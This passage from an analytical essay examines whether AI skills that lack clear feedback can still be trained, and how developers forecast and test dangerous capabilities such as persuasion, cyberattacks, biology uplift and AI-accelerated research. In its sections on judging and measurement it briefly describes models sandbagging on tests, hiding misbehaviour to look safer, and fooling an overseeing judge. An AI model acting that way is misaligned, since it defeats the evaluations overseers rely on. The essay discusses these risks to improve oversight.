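| Persuasion | Post-training cannot improve it ("cannot") | Measuring it at scale is impractical | Both | Measured changes of belief, and general training | −1 | Failed |
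| Judgement | AI will improve at it more slowly ("slower") | Results come late and experts disagree | Neither so far | Rubrics and a few expert comparisons | None so far | Still standing |

The 53 years for language is an upper limit, because Gold published only a theorem in 1967 and other people drew the conclusion about learners later. The figure for persuasion is negative because the evidence came before the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues published their work on training persuasive models in July 2025, and the commenter was replying to *The Three AI Pills*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in August 2026.

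Some researchers would dispute the verdict on language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether the model treats it as grammatical. If that is right, it weakens the evidence on both sides, since Lan and colleagues also relied on probabilities when they found that networks missed parasitic gaps. Anyone can judge GPT-3's fluency by reading its writing, without using probabilities. The verdict therefore seems safe for the ability to use a language, but less safe for a human-like sense of which sentences are impossible.

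Both of the "cannot" claims failed, while the three weaker claims still stand, at least on a strict reading. This is partly because a weaker claim rules out less, which makes it harder to refute. The verdicts alone are therefore poor evidence about which skills are hard to train, and how the premises failed is more informative.

### How each premise fails

The second premise fails when someone creates a way to score the skill. For language, the raw material already existed as ordinary text. For dialogue and persuasion, researchers had to pay people for it, but they asked simple questions about which of two replies was better or how far the person agreed with a statement. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

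Whether a score is usable also depends on the learner. In theorem proving, Lean's check stayed the same but became useful once researchers supplied problems that a prover could sometimes solve.

It is hard to predict when someone will find a usable score. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need insight, and argue that people can forecast grind much better. Devising a score often takes insight, while training against it is mostly grind. This may be why the second premise can hold for decades and then fail quickly. The boundary between grind and insight can also move. Their example of a goal that needed insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved in 2014, when they wrote. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, after developers had spent years training models on checkable mathematics.

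The first premise fails when a model gains a skill by transfer from other training, and the best evidence comes from persuasion. Models became more persuasive with more pretraining, and the researchers who compared AI with elite debaters gave the models instructions but no training. Such evidence is rarely conclusive, because developers don't publish everything they train on. Claude has got better at the Pokémon games it plays on a stream, although according to a notice there it has had no training on them. A forum commenter suspected that developers optimise for any benchmark that gets a lot of attention, and outsiders can't rule this out.

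A participant in the same discussion suggested measuring transfer as a ratio:

transfer = (proportional improvement on untrained tasks) / (proportional improvement on trained tasks)

If a model's score doubles on the trained tasks and rises by 10% on the others, the ratio of the two gains is 0.1. The participant guessed that the true ratio for hard-to-check tasks was lower. Another participant guessed that reaching a given level by training on other tasks takes three to ten times as many examples as training on the task itself. Neither guess is based on a measurement. If transfer only requires more examples, a developer who can get enough of them will eventually get the skill, but if transfer levels off early, more training on checkable tasks won't be enough.

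### Is judging easier than producing?

People often say the second premise failed because judging something is easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on learning from human feedback. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but checking a possible bug that a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Wei's example is Instagram, which took engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

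Experiments with language models mostly support the principle. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, compares how often three models got the steps of a solution right with how often they judged those steps correctly. On all but a few problems, the models judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. However, the comparison is biased towards judging. If 70 of a model's 100 steps are right, a judge that accepts every step will be right 70% of the time without finding any errors.

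In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this by measuring how far a judge beats the best score it could get by giving the same answer every time. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could recall them. Recognition also held up better than recall after further training on unrelated facts. The difference usually disappeared once a model had seen a fact often enough.

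A model can therefore sometimes judge attempts that it can't yet make, though not always reliably. After Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a question and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them. A developer who used such a model as a judge would reward outdated answers.

In theory, a model can rank answers correctly and still almost never produce a correct one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies a kind of reward model that scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular correct proof and the same chance of writing a particular flawed one. If training doubles the first chance and halves the second, the model will rank the two proofs correctly but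 still write the correct one only about twice in a billion attempts.

But judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but checking whether someone else's large number is the product of exactly two primes generally means factoring it, which is much harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a partial explanation. If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can judge other answers by comparing them with it. If there are many right answers, a producer can choose an easy one, but a judge has to assess whatever is submitted. Having many right answers doesn't always make judging hard, since there are infinitely many odd numbers and recognising one is trivial. But there are also many good conversations and good research questions, and nobody has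 an equally simple test for those. The principle is therefore least reliable for the skills that the lack-of-feedback argument is usually about.

Judging is also hard when someone is trying to fool the judge. An attacker can hide one flaw anywhere in a program, while the judge has to check all of it. Defenders of the principle reply that a judge can reject any program that is too complicated to follow, and that another AI can help by pointing out flaws. This is a good answer for the flaws that the second AI finds, but confirming those doesn't show that there are no others. If some flaws are hard to confirm even when someone points them out, people will rarely learn about them, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

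Models can also be better at producing than at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported that models often outperformed people at generating text and images but did worse than people at picking out the right answer or answering questions about what they had generated. Those models are old, but METR found more recently that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

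The principle fits dialogue best, because people who couldn't write a rule for good replies could still choose between two of them. It explains less about the other fields. Nobody judged GPT-3's sentences during pretraining, and Lean could check proofs long before provers learned much from it. Researchers in the persuasion experiments measured changes of opinion, so nobody had to assess how persuasive a message was. A skill can therefore be trainable even if nobody can judge it well, as long as someone can measure its effects.

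### What separates the failed claims from the others

Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list of conditions for good expert judgement, and feedback is only one of them. Experts also do better when they agree with one another, when the task is repetitive and when they can break the problem into parts. Similar conditions seem to matter for AI, although the list comes from research on people.

The more often raters agree, the more a developer can learn from each rating. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers each sided with the majority roughly 84% of the time. At that rate, a panel of five would pick the answer that most people prefer about 97% of the time. If raters sided with the majority only 55% of the time, a panel would need about 270 members to pick that answer 95% of the time. If raters had no shared preference, as may be the case when they judge the importance of research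 questions, a larger panel would not help.

The faster results arrive, the more attempts researchers can usually make. A proof takes seconds to check and a conversation takes minutes, so researchers could collect many thousands of results, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was worth pursuing. The claim about persuasion failed partly because a useful result was available within minutes. Persuasion would have looked harder if the researchers had wanted lasting changes of opinion, because each result would have taken months.

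The fields differ least in how much human work there is to imitate, since people have written a great deal in all of them. Published papers are incomplete training data for choosing research questions, because they usually leave out the questions that researchers considered and rejected. Imitation also has limits where examples are plentiful. In persuasion, for example, training a model on the most successful conversations made no measurable difference.

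Five fields are too few to separate these conditions, because judgement is at a disadvantage on nearly all of them. The best comparison is within Hall and Myers's study, where the newer models beat published papers on research design but mostly lost on the importance of the question. Design and importance had the same human work available and the same number of attempts, but the standards were fairly clear only for design. This suggests that agreement on standards matters a lot, although quick feedback may also have helped, since researchers can judge a design immediately.

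### Which claims people remember

People are more likely to remember and repeat a claim that failed, because it makes a better story, especially if its author was famous. So if someone finds four lack-of-feedback claims, three of which failed and one of which still stands, they can't conclude that 75% of all such claims fail.

To see how much this could matter, take some invented figures. Say that a failed claim has a 90% chance of getting into the record and a surviving one has a 30% chance. Three recorded failures then imply about 3/0.9 = 3.3 failures in total, and one recorded survivor implies about 1/0.3 = 3.3 survivors. The true failure share is 50%, not 75%. In general, with F recorded failures and S recorded survivors:

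true failure share = F / (F + S × a/b)

Here a is the chance that a failure gets into the record, and b is the chance that a survivor does. Only their ratio matters. The failure share stays at 75% if the ratio is 1 and falls to 25% if it is 9.

Nobody knows the ratio of right to wrong claims about feedback, but two assessments of claims by the AI critic Gary Marcus give very different impressions. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from February 2025, lists claims that had already failed. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted all 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts. Of those the evidence could settle, more were right than wrong, and the specific, technical ones did best. Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring, so the exact count deserves some caution, and many of the claims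 were about companies rather than what AI can learn. Still, the list of failures alone gives a poor idea of Marcus's whole record.

Selection also affects predictions that AI will arrive soon. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that people who make public predictions about AI give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The few well-known predictions from before 1980 were too early. But a 1970s survey, which covered about ten times as many people as made those predictions, suggests that most computer scientists then didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that people exaggerate the early hype about AI, which came mostly from a few prominent figures. Claude Shannon, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name, was much more cautious.

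### Other limits of a small record

Even a fair sample of four claims would prove little. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand and three of the four claims failed, there would be a 95% chance that the true rate was between about 28% and 95%.

The failures also aren't independent. GPT-3, InstructGPT, the systems that prove theorems and the persuasive chatbots all depend on pretraining with huge amounts of text. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the evidence. If the outcomes of n claims all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth only this many independent ones:

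effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With an invented correlation of 0.5, four claims count as only 1.6 independent claims. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a check that leads to the same conclusion, which is to ask whether a pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. If people had never put so much text online, the claims about language and persuasion would probably have survived much longer. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence about skills for which pretraining helps less.

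Checking these claims too early has the opposite effect, making the argument look better than it is. Observation can refute a claim that AI will never learn something, but it can't prove the claim right, so the share of failed claims in a fixed set can only rise. Someone who checked the claim about language in 2010 would have recorded it as still standing. Forgetting the claims that haven't failed makes the argument look worse than it is, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

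Strong claims are rare in print, so a record of them tends to mix very different sources. The "cannot" claim about persuasion came from a forum comment, while the researchers who studied dialogue and theorem proving chose their words carefully. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* is more typical of writing about persuasion. It guesses that superhuman ability in mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, partly because the feedback loop for persuasion seems long, but it also says that reinforcement learning could improve persuasion and that its author suspects the guess is wrong. No experiment could refute a claim with so many qualifications, though it probably expresses what most people believe more honestly.

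### How to build a better record

Armstrong and colleagues used some good methods to audit the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. They took 172 statements about 2009 from a book he published in 1999, and nine volunteers assessed them in random order. Of the predictions they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true. In one of the assessments Kurzweil commissioned, the figure was 102 out of 108, or 94%. Independent graders are clearly essential, but they don't remove all doubt. A second group of volunteers, working under less careful conditions, rated 57% of the statements false or weakly false, compared with 46% for the first group.

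They also recommend assessing predictions without knowing who made them, at least when the author isn't an expert. When this is impossible, a grader can imagine that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the prediction and see whether the verdict changes. This would help with claims about feedback, since people may be kinder to a famous researcher than to an anonymous commenter.

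Their study of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus shows why an audit should separate an observation from the conclusion drawn from it. In 1965, Dreyfus correctly identified serious problems for AI, including the ambiguity of language. But he wrongly concluded that no work with digital computers could contribute directly to building intelligent machines. Marking the whole argument right or wrong would hide either the mistake or the insight. Similarly, someone can be right that feedback on a skill is scarce but wrong to conclude that the skill cannot be trained.

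Choosing the questions before anyone knows the answers is the most reliable way to avoid selecting claims because they are memorable. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament that asked 169 people, some of them experts and others forecasters with strong track records, about risks to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on those 38. Nobody can quietly drop a failed forecast from such a record. But the short-term questions get answers first, so the results so far are weaker evidence about long-term forecasts.

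Nobody seems to have built a record like this for the lack-of-feedback argument, though it wouldn't be very hard. A researcher could collect every claim in one year's AI papers that some task has no reliable metric or reward. For each claim, the researcher would write down what would refute it before looking up what happened, then give it to several graders without the author's name. With 100 independent claims, the margin of error on the share that failed would be about 10 percentage points. AI models could do most of the searching and a first round of grading, as they did for Marcus's posts, while people regraded a random sample to check for consistent errors.

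## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

AI developers have to decide which dangerous skills to look for in their models long before anyone checks whether past claims that a skill cannot be trained were correct. The largest developers each publish a safety framework, which lists the capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Good tests are expensive, so the lists are short. If the people who write a list believe a harmful skill cannot be trained, they may leave it out, and the company then has no reason to test whether they were right.

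### Persuasion in the rules

Persuasion is the obvious candidate for this mistake, because OpenAI once had it on its list of tracked risks and then removed it. OpenAI's first framework, a 2023 beta, tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its replacement, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm, so a risk can be left off the list for lack of a test.

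OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping persuasion. It wrote that the framework covers only severe harms, as defined above, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't specify which criteria they fail. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. Measurement was probably not the main problem, because the framework has a separate list of "research categories", partly for capabilities that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, and persuasion isn't on that list either. Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that it thought persuasion couldn't be trained.

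According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to removing persuasion from the framework and said that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail. The objection has some force, because a ban on political campaigning restricts what customers do but doesn't measure how persuasive OpenAI's next model is. OpenAI says it still studies this, but no result would now automatically require stronger safeguards.

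Google, by contrast, announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" five months later, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A company representative told Axios (2025) that Google had developed new tests with human participants. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI told to steer them, an AI not told to do so, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, the researchers measure the participants' attitudes and behaviour.

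Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls the threshold "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent". It recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the threshold, because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI reasoned similarly about severity, but it removed the risk from its framework, while Google kept testing for it.

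The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also covers manipulation. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to assessing four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised European regulators to assess harmful manipulation, which its own framework leaves out.

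OpenAI's framework may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising it because its Astra model was approaching the highest threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that threshold, it was still using the April 2025 framework.

### Three capabilities

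The three capabilities that OpenAI tracks differ a lot in which of the four kinds of missing feedback affect them.

| Problem | Finding software flaws | Helping novices in a biology laboratory | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information exists | No | No | No |
| People can judge, but nobody can write the rule | No | Partly, since experts can recognise good advice | Yes, for choosing what to study |
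| Judging takes too much work | Rarely | Yes, if it means watching people work | Yes, for research plans |
| Results are late or noisy | Rarely | Yes | Yes for large training runs, less so for small experiments |

The lack-of-feedback argument never applied to finding software flaws, because a program can run an attack on a copy of the software, check whether it gets in, then reset the copy and try again. It can do this on thousands of copies at once. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level. Anyone who had ranked dangerous skills by how easily a computer can check them would have expected cybersecurity to be among the first to reach that level.

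In biology, the usual reason for doubt is tacit knowledge. Experienced laboratory workers do many things correctly that they can't explain, so their written protocols omit them. On this view, a model trained on text lacks this knowledge and can't pass it on to a beginner. The argument concerns both missing feedback and missing examples to imitate. It is stronger for a robot doing the work than for a model giving advice, since a beginner can tell the model what went wrong and ask what to try next. People also write about their failures, in theses and on forums as well as in protocols.

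OpenAI sets its lower biological threshold at meaningful help for a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background in the field. Researchers have run trials with people to test whether models give such help, because quizzing a model can't settle it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The effect was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 beginners in summer 2025, in which 5.2% of those who could use language models completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

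The trial weakly supports the tacit-knowledge argument for the models of mid-2025. Only about four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025, but not that it will remain one.

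### Research speed at Anthropic

Some work in AI research can be checked, and some depends on judgement. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes an internal Anthropic test of the checkable kind, in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Deciding which research is worth doing still takes judgement, and METR's capability tests suggest that models lag behind experts at such work. If research needs good judgement, this weakness might keep AI from speeding up its own development.

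From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up research there. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

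The published evidence is mainly an index that combines benchmark results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

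METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed, and it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on trust in METR's judgement, which is also hard to score.

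Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and on software improvements that make better use of it. If software used to supply a share s of progress, and growth in training compute hasn't changed, then doubling the overall pace requires software progress to speed up by

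x = 1 + 1/s

To double the overall pace of AI progress, software progress has to be three times as fast if software accounted for half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two-thirds. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much labour is needed, then raises the estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

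Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires 5.3 times as much labour if experimental compute is fixed, but only 2.5 times as much if compute grows in step with labour. Tadepalli estimates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The objection seems right about the direction, so Cotra's tenfold figure may be much too high.

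### Whether weak judgement limits the danger

Suppose that researchers used to spend a share j of their time on judgement that AI can't speed up, and that AI makes the rest of their work k times as fast. Their overall speed-up is then

speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/k)

If judgement that AI doesn't help with took 20% of researchers' time (j = 20%), and AI makes them ten times as fast at their other tasks (k = 10), they work about 3.6 times as fast overall. However good AI gets at the other tasks, they can't work more than five times as fast. For Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup to be right, that judgement must have taken less than a tenth of their time. If the true speedup is closer to threefold, it could have taken up to a third.

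Weak judgement can limit acceleration, but if METR is right, it didn't prevent a large one. This may be partly because researchers who can run many more experiments don't have to choose among them as carefully, though that only works while they have enough computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks but doesn't rule out compute becoming a bottleneck later.

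METR's estimate also covers only progress on well-specified tasks. Faster progress on such tasks makes models better at finding software flaws, whether or not their judgement improves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than it is. AI with poor judgement might then make models more capable much faster than it makes them safe, which would be more dangerous than speeding up safety and capabilities research together.

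Companies disagree about how much acceleration should cause alarm. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Google's lower threshold requires only that AI has "substantially" accelerated progress. Anthropic's policy, as Cotra describes it, sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

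### The measurement problem

Developers can use a score to train a skill and to test whether a model already has it. If a skill is hard to score, they may therefore not notice when a model acquires it by transfer from other training.

How much a negative test result should reassure anyone depends on the test. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous skill, and d the chance that the test would detect it. If the test never gives a false alarm, then after a negative result:

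P(model has the skill) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If the probability that a model has a skill is 30% and the test detects the skill 90% of the time, a negative result reduces the probability to about 4%. If the test detects it only 30% of the time, the probability is still 23%. The developer learns very little from the second test, although the two results look the same in a safety report.

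Several things make d low for skills like research judgement. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks for AI research mostly cover software engineering and do little to test how well a model generates ideas and chooses among them. Expert grading is slow, so testers see only a few attempts. Developers can briefly train a copy of the model on a dangerous task to bring out ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, but this is much harder without a usable automatic score. Even for the capabilities it tracks, OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use.

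Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of research, but with less confidence than before, because models scored so well on its most concrete tests that these no longer showed improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

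Testing a skill takes far fewer scores than training it, which makes the problem less severe. The biology trial measured 153 people, enough for a rough estimate of the effect but far too few to train a model on. Google DeepMind can likewise measure manipulation with human participants, whether or not training on such measurements is practical. A developer can therefore often test for a skill that it considers impractical to train, as long as the skill is on its list.

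Sometimes a developer can also measure the consequences of a skill instead of the skill itself. Google's framework does this for AI research. In most areas, Google has to assume that attackers may work harder than its own testers to bring out a dangerous ability, but it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Its own rate of progress is therefore good evidence of how much its models help. METR used the same approach at Anthropic. This approach detects a capability only after it has had an effect, which would be too late for a biological weapon.

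### Discounting the claim or treating it as a delay

Some forecasters would ignore every claim that a skill cannot be trained. Such claims have failed for both language and persuasion, and a model can acquire a skill by transfer even if nobody can score it. Skipping a persuasion test could also leave a company unaware that it has released a highly manipulative model, which is worse than wasting some money on an unnecessary test.

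But ignoring these claims also discards information about when skills will arrive. Persuasion improved much more slowly than mathematics, and judgement still lags behind programming. People tend to remember the claims that failed, and correcting for this makes the overall record look better. A developer that treated every conceivable skill as equally close would have to spread its testers thinly, and would probably have prepared too little for cyberattacks. The claim is more useful as a prediction that a hard-to-score skill will arrive later than a comparable skill that is easy to score.

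Forecasts of delay can go wrong because people tend to think of delays in years, although models improve at a changing rate. If judgement is two years behind programming at the old pace of progress, it is only one year behind at twice that pace, assuming progress in both speeds up equally. Even well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

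Treating the claim that a skill cannot be trained for lack of feedback as a prediction of delay seems most useful for deciding which tests to build first. An expected delay is a bad reason to drop the skill from the list, because nobody knows how long the delay will last, and testing is how a developer would find out that it has ended.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that, by the end of 2027, some developer's best model, released or not, will judge AI research proposals as well as an experienced researcher. Such a model could take over part of the work that still limits acceleration. In the test by Baig and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, and a model would have to reach 77% to match an experienced researcher. The forecaster would estimate the chance of a model reaching that level on several hundred new pairs.

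The model could learn this skill by training on a score for it or by transfer from other skills. The inputs below are guesses, but each is about something fairly specific.

1. There is a 50% chance that a developer collects enough expert comparisons, or enough results from real experiments, to make a usable score in time. A few thousand comparisons would be expensive but well within a large company's budget.
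2. If a developer does this, there is a 50% chance that training on the score brings a model to 77%. Comparisons worked well for InstructGPT, but research proposals are harder to judge than chatbot replies.
3. There is a 30% chance that a model gets there by transfer alone. At the recent pace, the next year could bring as much progress as two earlier years did, but 17 percentage points is a lot, and transfer may level off.

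Direct training therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the two routes are independent:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.30) = 47.5%

Direct training and transfer aren't fully independent routes to the skill, since a more capable model would do better by either, so 45% is a reasonable forecast. Someone who accepts only that a skill needs its own score would rule out transfer and forecast 25%. Someone who accepts only that no usable score will exist would rule out direct training and forecast 30%. A forecast of 0% requires certainty about both premises.

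The guess about transfer matters most, and people disagree widely about it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Anyone convinced by that extrapolation would have reason to put transfer far above 30%.

The following observations should change the forecast. The last column recalculates it with the same formula, so the figures compare with 47.5%.

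| Observation by mid-2027 | Changed input | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has collected several thousand expert comparisons and is training on them | Chance of a usable score rises to 100% | 65% |
| A model without such training reaches 70% on a large new set of pairs | Transfer rises to 60% | 70% |
| Two new generations of models stay near 60% | Transfer falls to 10% | 33% |
| Anthropic's rate of progress falls back to its earlier level | Transfer falls to 20% | 40% |

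If experienced researchers agree with one another much less than 77% of the time on new proposals, the forecaster should rewrite the question instead of adjusting the number, because a model would have no clear standard to reach.

If nobody reports a result, the forecast should change less than one might expect. Suppose that by the end of 2027 nobody has reported a model that reaches 77%. If there was only a 50% chance that someone would run a good enough test on the best model and publish the outcome, the formula for negative results lowers the forecast from 45% to 29%. The forecast would fall below 10% only if that chance were at least 87%, which would require regular, large tests of unreleased models by people who are free to publish what they find.
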